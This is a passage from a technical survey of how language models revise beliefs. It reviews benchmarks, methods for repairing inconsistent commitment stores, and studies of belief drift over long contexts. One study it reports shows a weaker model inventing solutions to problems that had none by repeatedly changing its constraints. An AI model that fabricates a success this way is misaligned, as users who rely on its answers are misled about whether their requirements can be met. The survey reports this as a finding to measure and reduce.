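*AGM-Bench* tests models against six postulates for a single revision and the Darwiche-Pearl postulates for repeated revision, using 2,400 synthetic scenarios. All seven frontier models satisfied the success and consistency postulates at high rates but systematically violated inclusion and preservation. They accepted the new information without contradicting themselves, but also changed beliefs it did not affect. A migration assistant with this fault would accept the Friday date but become unsure whether the report will be in French.

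When the scenarios called for several revisions in a row, the models both kept retracted information and dropped unaffected beliefs. The two reasoning-trained models that the abstract names, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled a single revision better than standard chat models but deteriorated faster over several. The abstract gives no rates for these results, and a faster decline need not mean a worse final result. For example, a model whose accuracy falls from 95% to 75% declines faster than one that falls from 80% to 70%, but is still more accurate at the end.

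### Withdrawing one reason for a conclusion

A conclusion can have more than one reason behind it. Suppose the migration assistant must choose the client's preferred day if there is one, and otherwise the cheapest day. The client prefers Friday, so the assistant chooses Friday. If the client then withdraws the preference, Friday is still correct only if it is the cheapest day.

In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) test ten open-weight models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on cases like this. Each model received some evidence and answered a question. The researchers then withdrew part of the evidence and repeated the question, leaving the first answer in the conversation. They used four datasets:

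- SimplePriority, which they created, has three candidates with scores. A candidate with priority wins, and otherwise the highest score wins. The update withdraws the priority.
- bAbI has reports of people's movements and asks where someone is now.
- FOLIO and ProofWriter have premises and a statement, which the model labels true, false or unknown.

Every dataset includes cases where the answer should stay the same and cases where it should change. The table shows average accuracy when the models answered directly and when they wrote a brief reason before answering.

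| Dataset | Before the withdrawal | Should stay, direct | Should change, direct | Should stay, with reasons | Should change, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplePriority | 100.0% | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% | 79.8% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

The results on SimplePriority are the easiest to interpret, because the models answered almost every initial question correctly. When one reason for an answer was then withdrawn, the models abandoned the answer in more than half of the cases where it was still correct, as if the conclusion had been withdrawn too.

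The models differed widely around the average. When the answer should have stayed the same, Qwen3-32B was right 97.8% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 91.1%, but Qwen3-14B was right only 17.1% of the time and OLMo-3-7B 0.2%. When the answer should have changed, OLMo-3-7B was right 98.9% of the time. It must have been comparing scores, since picking one of the other two candidates at random would be right only half the time, but it apparently left the candidate who had lost priority out of the comparison.

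The models' written reasons contain the same mistake. In one case, two Gemma models chose a candidate with "the highest score at 774", although the candidate who had just lost priority had scored 837. Park and colleagues selected this case because many models got it wrong, so it doesn't show how common the error is.

The FOLIO results probably have a different explanation. In the paper's example, the model has concluded that Milo is an animal because Milo is a cat and every cat is an animal. The researchers then withdraw the unrelated premise that Anna is a teacher, so the model's original reason still holds and there is no second reason to overlook. A model that answers "unknown" here may simply give that answer after any withdrawal, which would be correct in every FOLIO case where the answer should change. Gemma 3 4B came close to this pattern, with 7.2% accuracy when the answer should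 stay the same and 89.8% when it should change. The FOLIO figures also rest on only 24 original problems, which the researchers expanded to 500 by renaming, reordering and negating.

On ProofWriter, some models also answered "false" when a statement had merely lost its support, which treats contraction (giving up a belief) as accepting the opposite. Qwen3-32B, for instance, wrote that a statement could not be derived and then labelled it false.

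### Instructions and fine-tuning

Park and colleagues tried thirteen instructions on five of the models and found that they had little effect. The most effective kind told the model to judge from the remaining evidence and keep its previous answer if that evidence still supported it. When the models answered directly, these targeted instructions raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points on cases where the answer should stay the same, compared with 1.4 points for general advice to be careful. The targeted instructions raised accuracy by 8.6 points on SimplePriority but lowered it slightly on FOLIO.

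Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, worked much better. Park and colleagues trained the same five models on correct answers to 500 examples per dataset (1,000 for SimplePriority) and tested them on separate cases. They also tested whether a model trained only on SimplePriority improved on the other datasets. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Test dataset | Should stay, trained on same dataset | Should stay, trained on SimplePriority | Should change, trained on same dataset | Should change, trained on SimplePriority |
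|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplePriority | +44.5 | – | +9.2 | – |
| bAbI | +31.5 | +5.8 | +44.7 | +5.1 |
| FOLIO | +36.1 | +6.0 | +2.3 | −3.6 |
| ProofWriter | +53.2 | +2.0 | +33.7 | +2.6 |

After training on SimplePriority, every model scored about 99% or more on it, but the gains transferred little to other datasets. This suggests that the models mostly learned patterns specific to the task rather than a general habit of checking what still supports a conclusion. Transfer also varied by model. On the FOLIO cases where the answer should stay the same, Gemma 3 4B gained 23.4 points and Llama-3.1-8B lost 10.8.

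Training one model on all four datasets in turn improved its performance on both kinds of case. Its accuracy on earlier datasets sometimes fell as training continued, but mixing in examples from those datasets prevented most of the losses. A developer could therefore probably train an assistant to handle several familiar kinds of withdrawal, but should test it on unfamiliar ones before assuming it has learned to revise.

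### Updating by too much or too little

When new information makes a statement more or less probable without settling it, the size of the change in a model's confidence matters as well as the direction. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compares models with an ideal Bayesian reasoner as evidence arrives over a conversation. It covers seven open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

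In the simplest task, a model sees 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias, one per turn, and predicts the next flip. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads is

(number of heads + 1) / (number of flips + 2).

With a uniform prior, the probability of heads on the next flip is 70% after six heads in eight flips. The models usually moved their estimates in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones frequently moved too far towards 0% or 100%.

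A second task tests what a model infers separately from how it uses that inference. The model sees 50 film ratings by one user, decides which of four types the user belongs to, and predicts the user's rating of another film. Samanta and colleagues measured how far the model's probabilities were from the Bayesian ones as the percentage of probability that would have to move for the two to match.

| Model | Distance for user type | Distance for next rating |
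|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The larger models were better at identifying the user, but their probabilities for the rating were further from the correct ones. Some distance is expected because the models received only average ratings for each type, while the Bayesian reasoner had the full distributions. But all the models had the same information, so overconfidence is a more likely reason that the distance grew with size. A model that puts nearly all its probability on the wrong rating can end up further from the correct distribution than one that spreads its probability over several ratings.

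Stating the inferred type in the prompt improved some models' rating predictions, though the gains were modest and uneven. This resembles recording a conclusion in a commitment store for the model to use later.

The other two tasks use evidence in ordinary language, which has no exact Bayesian answer. In one, the models judged the urgency of medical symptoms. Five of the seven gave the correct urgency level a lower probability when they talked to a simulated patient who reported accurately than when they only read the symptoms. The difference was between 5 and 17 percentage points, and it was within the noise for the two largest models. In the other task, which used 100 posts about social conflicts, the models were less likely to blame a person when talking to them than when only reading the same facts. A model's revisions can therefore depend on its role in the conversation as well as on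 the evidence.

### Where the tests disagree

Park and colleagues found models that gave up conclusions too easily, but *DeltaLogic* mostly found models that kept conclusions they should have revised. In its tests of four small models, Qwen3-4B kept its old answer in 60% of the cases where the answer should have changed. It got every ProofWriter case wrong when a supporting premise was removed. Phi-4-mini did much better, with 85% accuracy after the changes. Each of these two models was tested on only 20 cases.

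Park and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B. On SimplePriority, it was right in every case where the answer should change but in only 29.2% of cases where it should stay the same. On ProofWriter, it was right in 15.4% of cases where the answer should change and 49.0% of cases where it should stay the same. Since the same model can look easily swayed on one task and stubborn on another, differences between models cannot be the whole explanation.

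How the tester presents the change probably matters too. Park and colleagues tell the model which statement to withdraw. *DeltaLogic* gives the model a revised list of premises, and the model has to notice the difference. An explicit withdrawal draws attention to the old answer and may suggest that it was wrong, while a missing premise is easy to overlook.

In *ReviseQA* (2025), Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona add and remove facts and rules over several turns, and the model must reconsider its conclusion after each edit. They report that current models often fail to stay logically consistent, though their abstract gives no figures. Park and colleagues point out that *ReviseQA* removes premises only when the removal changes the answer. The test would therefore never penalize a model for abandoning its conclusion whenever a premise is removed.

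| Test | What changes | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-R | a new conditional statement | models that update well tend to hold firm badly |
| *AGM-Bench* | new, sometimes contradictory statements | models accept the news but disturb unrelated beliefs |
| Park and colleagues | an announced withdrawal | models often drop conclusions that still hold |
| *DeltaLogic* | one premise added or removed | most small models tested keep outdated conclusions or always answer "uncertain" |
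| *ReviseQA* | facts and rules, over several turns | models often fail to stay consistent |
| *BayesBench* | evidence, usually one piece per turn | smaller models often update too little, larger ones too much |

On SimplePriority, a model that always chose the best of the other two candidates would average 50%, and so would a model that always repeated its first answer. Distinguishing these models requires separate scores for the two kinds of case.

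### Whether reasoning helps

Writing out reasons helped the models that Park and colleagues tested, mainly when the answer should stay the same. Accuracy in these cases rose by 12.6 to 27.8 points, depending on the dataset. When the answer should change, accuracy rose on bAbI and ProofWriter and fell slightly on the other two datasets. On Belief-R, by contrast, step-by-step prompting made no significant difference, and asking models to plan first added only about one point.

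This difference makes sense if reasoning helps mainly with working out an answer. SimplePriority requires comparing three numbers, and ProofWriter may require chaining several rules. Belief-R is difficult because the model must decide whether a new condition is a requirement or an alternative, and it can reason at length from the wrong interpretation.

*BayesBench* reads each model's probabilities directly from the answer options, without letting it reason first. Its results therefore do not conflict with Filbry and colleagues' finding that newer models updated almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires in a simple task when they could reason. The faster decline of reasoning models in *AGM-Bench* is harder to explain. Their written reasoning might leave more outdated statements in the context for later steps to use. Testing this would require varying how much of its earlier reasoning remains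 in the model's context.

### What counts as a correct revision

When new information contradicts old commitments, more than one revision is often acceptable. When the migration assistant accepts M1, for example, it can reasonably give up M2, M3 or both. A test with a single correct answer would mark two of these three revisions as mistakes.

Park and colleagues avoid this problem by specifying which premises to withdraw, so the correct answer is whatever follows from the rest. *BayesBench* avoids it in the coin and film tasks by fixing the initial probabilities and how the evidence arises. *AGM-Bench* can avoid it by checking for properties that every acceptable revision shares, but its preservation test is stricter than the eight AGM postulates.

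Removing a premise from a list also differs from contraction. If the tester deletes "the migration is on Friday" but leaves "the migration is on Friday at 6 pm", the Friday date still follows, so the assistant should keep it under Park and colleagues' standard. But a user who says "forget about Friday" almost certainly wants the assistant to drop both statements.

Some of the apparent errors may come from sensible assumptions about conversation. People seldom announce a change that makes no difference, so a model may infer from a withdrawal that the answer should change. Comparing the models with people on the same questions would show how much of the gap such assumptions explain. They would not justify the answer of the Gemma models that called 774 the highest score when another candidate had 837.

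All these tests also check fewer commitments than a commitment store holds. Park and colleagues ask about one conclusion after one withdrawal, so they cannot detect damage to other commitments.

### Implicit changes and newer models

In long interactions, people often mention a change without stating its consequences. A user who says that the company has moved from Dublin to Lyon may not add that the assistant's list of Irish public holidays is now out of date. *STALE* (2026) tests whether agents recognise that a new observation has invalidated an older memory when nothing explicitly links the two. *PACMI* (2026) reports that agents often fail at this, and that searching for relevant memories does not help because an outdated memory can be highly relevant. Deleting the outdated memory is not always right, since it may still be true of the past. *PACMI* therefore tracks which memories depend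 on which others and preserves outdated ones as history.

The strongest models of late 2026 are also far more capable than those in the published results. *BayesBench* tested models from 2024, and Park and colleagues tested models with at most 32 billion parameters. Larger models may handle the simplest cases. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on SimplePriority, but when it answered directly, it kept only 40.8% of the FOLIO conclusions it should have kept.

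In a pilot for *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested three larger and more recent models on 135 puzzles. The models had to track which rules still fitted the evidence and ignore irrelevant remarks. The puzzles stated all the relevant evidence explicitly, but Qwen3.5-Plus made errors on 46.7% of them, DeepSeek-V3.2 on 31.9% and GPT-5.2 on 20.0%.

Programs that generate new problems can help testers keep up with new models. *DERELAB* (2026) generates problems that test how models handle conclusions that new information can overturn, and whether they show confirmation bias. *ArgGYM* (2026) generates similar problems and computes the correct answers exactly. Developers can also use exact answers during training to reward a model for revising correctly, but *ArgGYM* notes that the tools for this are still much less developed than those for mathematics and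 code.

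## Repairing a conflicting set

A user's new message can force the migration assistant to revise its commitments, but a store can also contain conflicts that nobody has noticed yet. M1 to M6 already contain two, the conflict among M1, M2 and M3 about backups and the contradiction between M4 and M5 about client data. Sven Ove Hansson's consolidation operation repairs an inconsistent belief base by removing enough statements to make it consistent, without adding any.

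### Consolidation and kernel contraction

Consolidation is contraction by a contradiction, written ⊥: it removes statements from an inconsistent belief base until the base no longer entails ⊥. This works only for belief bases, because an inconsistent belief set contains every sentence, so the assistant's original statements can't be told apart from the rest.

Hansson's kernel contraction is one way to decide what to remove. Fermé, Saez and Sanz (2003), in *Multiple Kernel Contraction*, give the definitions, which amount to three steps for contracting a base B by a statement p:

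1. Find the kernels, which are the minimal subsets of B that entail p.
2. Apply an incision function, which selects at least one statement from every kernel and nothing from outside them.
3. Remove the selected statements.

When p is ⊥, the kernels are the minimal inconsistent subsets, so the selected statements form a hitting set. M6 belongs to no kernel, so it is always kept.

An incision function can remove more statements than necessary. Suppose the store also contains M7 (a Friday migration requires the new servers to be live by Thursday) and M8 (they will not be). The function may then select M1, M2 and M4, since each belongs to a kernel, even though M2 conflicts with nothing once M1 is gone. Kernel contraction allows this loss because it requires only that a removed statement contributed to some conflict, while partial meet contraction prevents it by satisfying the stricter relevance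 postulate. A developer can also prevent it by requiring a minimal hitting set, in which restoring any one removed statement would bring back a conflict.

Engineers use the same construction to find faults in machines. They describe how a circuit should behave, assume that every component works, and look for assumptions to give up when an observation contradicts the description. Raymond Reiter proved in 1987 that the minimal sets of components to blame are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal conflicts among these assumptions. Wassermann, in *Local Diagnosis*, connects this result to kernel contraction and adds two refinements that would suit a commitment store:

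- The incision function can have a preferred set to cut from. It cuts only from that set as long as every conflict contains one of its members. For an assistant, the set could be its own guesses, which would protect the client's requirements.
- The search can start from the simple statements in the new observation and follow links to related ones. In a circuit with eleven components, this leaves three to consider. News about the backup would likewise not require rechecking what the assistant said about the report.

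### The six minimal repairs

M1 to M6 have six minimal repairs, each with two withdrawals. The table shows what the remaining statements imply.

| Withdrawn | Migration on Friday | Backup finished by Thursday | Client data stays in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 and M4 | no | no | no |
| M1 and M5 | no | no | yes |
| M2 and M4 | yes | no | no |
| M2 and M5 | yes | no | yes |
| M3 and M4 | yes | yes | no |
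| M3 and M5 | yes | yes | yes |

All six repairs are equally good by the repair cost, but a manager who acted on them would do very different things. Withdrawing M2 is probably the most dangerous choice, because the company would then migrate without a backup. Three common rules for choosing give different results:

- **Entrenchment.** If general requirements outrank single facts, M2 stays. This rules out two repairs and leaves four, because it doesn't settle whether to withdraw M1 or M3, or M4 or M5.
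- **Source reliability.** Suppose M1 was the assistant's guess, M2 came from an engineer and M3 from the backup system. M4 is in the client's contract, and the assistant inferred M5 from a server's name. The least reliable statements are M1 and M5.
- **Recency.** If the assistant made the statements in numerical order, keeping the newer side of each conflict means withdrawing M1 and M4.

Ranking statements by recency or by reliability gives the same result for the migration here but different results for client data, where ranking by recency keeps a careless inference over a contract. Recency works well for facts that change, such as the state of a backup. A sensible default is to rank by source reliability first and use recency only between statements from the same source.

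### Weighted constraint solving

Early systems for language models used numerical weights to resolve conflicts. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) stored a model's yes-or-no answers about 85 animals and plants, along with rules such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". Each answer had a weight based on the model's confidence, and each rule had a weight too. A weighted MaxSAT solver then chose the truth values that minimised the total weight of overturned answers and broken rules.

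For example, the model classified a pine as both a plant and a vertebrate, which the rules exclude. Marking "a pine is a plant" as false would have conflicted with other answers, such as that a pine is a tree, so the solver marked "a pine is a vertebrate" as false.

By the end of the test, the solver had raised F1 from 69 to 86 out of 100 and consistency, the share of applicable rules that the answers obeyed, from about 72% to about 95%. The F1 gain is less impressive than it looks because Kassner and colleagues labelled some facts by hand and derived the rest using the same rules as the solver, so obeying the rules was bound to raise the score.

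The solver also reversed some correct answers. For example, the model answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver changed this to say that it is. Rats have tails and catch mice, the rules weakly associate both traits with cats, and enough weak rules together outweighed the model's answer.

*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) introduces ConCoRD, a system that removes the need for handwritten rules. ConCoRD takes several candidate answers to each question and uses a natural language inference model to estimate which answers entail or contradict each other. A MaxSAT solver then selects answers by weighing these estimates against the original model's confidence. In one example, the original model's most likely answer for the capital of both Georgia and Afghanistan is "Tbilisi".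 ConCoRD detects the contradiction and changes the answer for Afghanistan to "Kabul".

On BeliefBank's questions, ConCoRD raised the smaller model's F1 from 0.83 to 0.91 and its consistency from 0.84 to 0.92. The same solver with the handwritten rules reached an F1 of only 0.86.

ConCoRD's constraints link only two statements at a time, which limits the conflicts it can repair. In Mitchell and colleagues' opening example, a model answers that a sparrow is a bird and that birds have feet, but that a sparrow does not have feet. The conflict involves all three answers, so a pairwise detector can find it only if it has already learned that birds have feet. The connection between a Friday migration and a late backup comes only from M2, not from background knowledge of this kind.

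### How QXR isolates a conflict

QXR, the method that He and colleagues propose, can find larger conflicts because it asks a language model about sets of claims of any size. It repeats three steps:

1. Ask the model whether all the remaining claims can be true together, and stop if it says yes.
2. Otherwise, find one minimal conflict with QuickXplain, an algorithm that Ulrich Junker published in 2004.
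3. Remove a hitting set for the conflicts found in this round, and go back to the first step.

QuickXplain splits the claims into two halves. It searches the first half for necessary claims, with the second half as background, and then searches the second half with only those necessary claims as background. If the background is already inconsistent, it can discard the claims it is searching.

Suppose QXR has already removed M5. The remaining claims are still inconsistent, so QuickXplain splits them into M1 and M2 on one side and M3, M4 and M6 on the other. Each half is consistent, so checking the halves separately would find nothing. QuickXplain proceeds as follows:

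1. M2, M3, M4 and M6 are consistent together, but adding M1 makes them inconsistent. M1 is therefore necessary.
2. M1, M3, M4 and M6 are consistent together, but adding M2 makes them inconsistent. M2 is also necessary.
3. The search moves to the second half, with M1 and M2 as background. M1, M2, M4 and M6 are consistent, but adding M3 makes them inconsistent, so M3 is necessary.
4. M1, M2 and M3 are inconsistent by themselves, so M4 and M6 can both go.

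The result is the backup conflict. For a conflict of k claims among N, QuickXplain needs on the order of k log N questions. With three conflicting claims among a hundred, k log₂ N is about 20, though the actual number of questions can be a few times higher. He and colleagues also prove that any method that always finds a hidden conflict with such yes-or-no questions needs, in the worst case, at least log₂ of the number of possible conflicts, which is 18 questions here. QuickXplain saves few questions when the conflict includes nearly every claim, as with the ten claims about five servers.

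The third step uses a greedy rule that repeatedly removes the claim that appears in the most unresolved conflicts. This rule can have little effect in the main experiments, because QXR treats all the claims as one group and finds only one conflict per round. Every claim in that conflict is then tied, and QXR picks one by a fixed rule. With M1 to M8, it could remove M3 for the backup conflict, then M7 for the server conflict, and then M4 or M5, making three removals when two would be enough. A developer could avoid this by storing the earlier conflicts and choosing a new hitting set for all of them each round. After finding the server conflict, the program would then restore M3 and remove M1, which resolves both the backup and server conflicts.

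QXR also depends on the judge's answer about the whole set. If the model misses a conflict among 200 claims, the procedure stops immediately, even if it would have detected the same conflict in a group of three.

### QXR against a single request

He and colleagues compared QXR with a single prompt that gave the model all the claims and asked for a consistent list. They built test sets from two fact-checking datasets, VitaminC and FEVER. Each VitaminC set has about 28 claims, with two to six planted contradictions, and each FEVER set has about 34 statements and up to 28 conflicts. Recall is the share of claims worth keeping that a method kept.

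| Judge | VitaminC, single request | VitaminC, QXR | FEVER, single request | FEVER, QXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.854 | 0.975 | 0.805 | 0.977 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.877 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.977 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.617 | 0.957 | 0.901 | 0.947 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.574 | 0.968 | 0.984 | 0.958 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.730 | 0.990 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.926 | 0.995 | 0.975 | 0.980 |
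| Mistral Large 2 | 0.603 | 0.978 | 0.780 | 0.990 |

On VitaminC, QXR kept more of the good claims than the single request did with all seven judges. Precision, the share of kept claims that belonged in the repaired set, fell slightly for five of them. On FEVER, the single request did better than QXR with Opus 4.6 (an F1 of 0.989 against 0.964) and nearly as well with GPT-OSS-120B (0.976 against 0.985). Whether QXR's extra calls are worthwhile therefore depends on the model and the kind of conflict.

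The comparison favours QXR in several ways. He and colleagues say their single request was for the largest consistent subset, but in the prompt they print, they ask only for mutually consistent facts. A model that returned a short, safe list was following that instruction. Recall remained low when they tried four other prompts, including step-by-step reasoning, but they didn't ask for the largest subset in any of those either.

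The single request is also a weak baseline. About four of the 28 VitaminC claims must be deleted, so a method that deleted nothing would have a recall of 1, a precision of about 0.86 and an F1 of about 0.92. That F1 is higher than the single request's with six of the seven judges. QXR does better still, with F1 scores between 0.96 and 0.98. Opus 4.6's precision on the single request was 0.654, well below the 0.86 for deleting nothing, so deleting too many claims cannot fully explain the single request's poor results. The prompt requires the model to copy out every claim it keeps, so some of the failures may have been formatting errors.

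VitaminC also doesn't test joint inconsistency without a contradictory pair, the problem that motivates QXR, because every conflict that He and colleagues planted there is a pair. A good pairwise detector could in principle find them all, but the experiments don't include such a detector. FEVER is somewhat closer, because a false claim there conflicts with an evidence set that may contain several statements. A direct test would plant conflicts like M1, M2 and M3.

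He and colleagues also tested QXR on passages retrieved to answer a question, with 30 claims and ten conflicts per set. F1 rose for four of the five judges, for example from 0.724 to 0.863 for Claude Haiku 4.5. It fell for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 0.882 to 0.870.

### Repair with a solver

Salla and colleagues use a solver instead of a language model to judge consistency. Their test has 390 "case files", each a set of premises with bundles of about five related questions. After each answer, the solver checks the extracted formulas against the premises. If they conflict, the repair has two steps:

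1. Obtain an unsatisfiable core, which is a subset of the commitments that already conflicts with the premises.
2. Show the core to the model and ask for a repair. The model can change its latest answer, weaken the formula or withdraw earlier answers.

Among the repairs that work, the program chooses the one that withdraws the fewest earlier answers. This is almost the opposite of favoring the most recent answers, so an early mistake tends to be kept and later answers dropped instead. After two failed attempts, the program drops the latest commitment and records "unknown".

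Salla and colleagues measure consistency in four ways. The last column shows each measure's value for the migration store if the assistant makes the six statements in order and withdraws none.

| Metric | Definition | M1 to M6 |
|---|---|---|
| Set consistency | share of bundles whose final store is consistent | 0 |
| Prefix consistency | share of steps after which the store is consistent | 2/6 |
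| Contradiction density | share of steps that turn a consistent store inconsistent | 1/6 |
| Revision cost | average number of commitments that must change to restore consistency | 2 |

Contradiction density says little unless the model makes repairs along the way, since otherwise a store can become inconsistent only once.

The results for DeepSeek-R1 are typical of the five models that Salla and colleagues tested most fully. "Check only" means the program replaces a conflicting answer with "unknown" without attempting a repair. Time is relative to the direct answer.

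| Method | Accuracy | Set consistency | Revision cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.80 | 0.56 | 1.9 | 1.00 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.84 | 0.60 | 1.7 | 1.16 |
| Majority vote of 20 answers | 0.86 | 0.63 | 1.6 | 2.75 |
| Check only | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.6 | 1.30 |
| Check and repair | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.3 | 1.55 |

The rise in set consistency from 0.56 to 0.94 is less informative than it looks, because the method enforces the same property that the metric measures. The program rejects any answer that would make the store inconsistent, and it can always answer "unknown", which adds nothing to the store. It should therefore score close to 1 even if its answers are poor. The shortfall presumably comes from solver timeouts, extraction errors and repairs that the program abandoned.

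Accuracy is the better test because the method does not enforce it. Accuracy rose five points over direct answers, but step-by-step reasoning alone gained four and the majority vote gained six. This shows that the method achieved consistency without lowering accuracy. It also didn't achieve consistency by abstaining more, since the share of "unknown" answers stayed between 16% and 19% for the two models with published figures.

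Besides the mismatched sample sizes in its check of extraction accuracy, the paper has other internal discrepancies that make its exact figures uncertain:

- It says that solvers verified all the labels, but elsewhere reports solver checks on only 50 of the 390 case files. The rest rely on agreement among annotators.

- DeepSeek-R1's baseline has an accuracy of 0.80 and a set consistency of 0.56 in one table, but 0.68 and 0.62 in another.
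- The revision costs are difficult to reconcile with the consistency rates. If consistent bundles count as zero, an average of 1.9 means that each inconsistent bundle needed about 4.3 changes, out of roughly five answers. If only inconsistent bundles count, the average cannot fall to 0.3, because each one needs at least one change.

Most of the gain in set consistency came from rejecting conflicting answers. This check alone raised average consistency across the five models from 0.52 to 0.84. Asking the model to try again raised it to 0.88 when the model was not shown the core, and to 0.91 when it was.

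The core may be more useful for helping a model recognise that a conflict is real. In *From Errors to Proofs*, Sarkar (2026) had two models translate 77 scheduling, seating and similar problems into constraints for a solver. When the constraints had no solution, the model received either the solver's bare message or a minimal core. The core came with an explanation that the model had either mistranslated one of the listed constraints or found a problem that really had no solution.

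Fourteen of the problems had no solution. When the weaker model saw only the solver's message, it kept changing its constraints until it had invented solutions to 79% of these problems. With the core, this fell to 7%. The stronger model invented none either way, and its overall accuracy barely changed (88.3% with the message and 89.6% with the core). The exact rates are uncertain because 7% of fourteen is a single problem, but the difference is large. If a client asks an assistant for a Friday migration, a finished backup and a backup window that ends on Saturday, the assistant should say that these requirements conflict. A repair procedure that always returns a consistent set would hide the conflict from the client.

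### When the smallest repair deletes the truth

The smallest repair is not always the right one. With M1 to M8, every repair that withdraws only two statements removes M1, even if the client has confirmed the Friday date and the assistant only guessed the other statements. He and colleagues warn that consistency is not the same as truth, and that automatic removal may suppress valid minority evidence. Their scoring does not measure this risk, because it compares each result with the closest of the smallest possible repairs. A method could therefore delete the true claim from every contradictory pair and still get a perfect score.

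One reply is to give each statement a weight. The program then looks for the hitting set H with the lowest total weight, where w(s) is the cost of withdrawing statement s:

minimise Σ w(s) over all s in H, such that H contains a member of every minimal conflict.

Statements that must stay can be treated as hard constraints, which the solver may never break. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) uses hard and soft constraints to represent users' preferences.

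If the weights come from probabilities and errors are independent, the natural choice is w = log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the statement is true. Suppose M2, M3, M7 and M8 each have a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. Keeping M1 means withdrawing two of these statements, one from each conflict, so the combined odds against this are 16 to 1. The program therefore keeps M1 only if its probability is above 16/17, or about 94%.

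Even a well-weighted repair can remove a statement that is probably true. If M1 has a probability of 0.9, the best repair withdraws it. But there are four ways to keep M1 and withdraw one statement from each conflict. Each is less likely than the best repair, with a relative probability of 0.9 × 0.8² × 0.2² ≈ 0.023, but together they total about 0.092. If M1 is false, M2 and M7 are automatically true, because they only state what a Friday migration requires, while M3 and M8 can each be true or false. These possibilities total 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064. M1 therefore still has a 59% chance of being true (0.092 out of 0.156). A program that must decide whether to rely on M1 should calculate this probability instead of checking whether the best repair keeps M1.

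Weighted repair also requires a way to set the weights. In the rat example, they came from the model's confidence and a small calibration set, and many weak rules together still outweighed a correct answer. Ranking sources by hand is cruder, but it prevents guesses, however many, from overriding what the client said.

A second option is to ask the user, since one well-chosen question can settle several conflicts. If the assistant asks whether the migration is still on Friday and the answer is no, withdrawing M1 resolves both the backup conflict and the server conflict. If the answer is yes, M1 becomes a hard constraint and the assistant knows that two other statements are wrong. In a similar test by Kassner and colleagues, a person corrected the mistaken beliefs, six on average, after the first tenth of the questions. Final F1 and consistency each rose by two points beyond the direct effect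 of the corrections. But the test was brief, and users will not answer a question about every conflict in a long interaction. The assistant should ask when the possible repairs would lead to different actions, as they would for where client data is kept but may not for a detail in an old summary.

When nobody can answer yet, the assistant can keep both sides and mark them as disputed. The methods for reasoning with contradictions then let it keep using M6 without relying on M4 or M5. This is also reasonable when the judge is unsure. He and colleagues suggest replacing the judge's yes-or-no answer with a score, and abstaining or asking again when the score is close to the threshold.

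Marking both conflicting statements as disputed preserves the true one, but the user still doesn't know which one is true. A consistency score has to count disputed statements separately, because otherwise an assistant could get a perfect score by marking everything it had said as disputed.

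## Keeping commitments over long interactions

An assistant may not keep to its store even after the store has been repaired. The migration assistant has drifted if, two hundred turns after settling on Friday, it starts planning for Monday without any correction or new information. The same change would be correct if the client had moved the date, so a test of stability has to establish why a model's answers changed as well as how often.

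### How views shift as context accumulates

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, gave them a longer task, and then asked the question again. They used four tasks:

- In debate, two models argue opposite sides and try to convince each other.
- In persuasion, one model spends ten rounds trying to change another's mind with a set technique, such as supplying facts or appealing to empathy.
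- In reading, the model reads up to 80,000 words of conservative or progressive political writing.
- In research, the model searches the web for material on the same kinds of topic and takes notes.

For debate and persuasion, they questioned the models on 30 moral dilemmas and on 30 requests that one model would answer and another would refuse. For reading and research, they used 51 political survey questions on subjects such as gun control. They also gave the models practical tasks in which the choice of action implied a position. For example, choosing a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism.

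The table shows the percentage of stated views that changed, then the percentage of actions that changed. The persuasion figures are for persuasion by supplying facts.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55 / 41 | 73 / 43 | 14 / 10 | 2 / 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25 / 40 | 27 / 38 | 18 / 18 | 11 / 15 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24 / 18 | 24 / 19 | 7 / 16 | 5 / 11 |
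| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44 / 24 | 38 / 25 | 12 / 9 | 10 / 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13 / 26 | 10 / 24 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27 / 23 | 11 / 25 |

Views and actions did not always change together. After doing research, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10% of its stated views but 24% of its actions. A commitment store that records only statements would miss some of these changes.

During persuasion, the stated views of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 shifted mostly in the early rounds, while their actions kept changing as the conversation went on. Reading a larger amount of conservative text generally produced more change, while progressive texts produced change early or not at all.

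The political texts were only in Grok 4's context, so its parameters did not change and the effect would not carry over to a new conversation without the texts. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by the study's lead author, nevertheless describes the model as having been "trained" on them.

### Separating drift from warranted change

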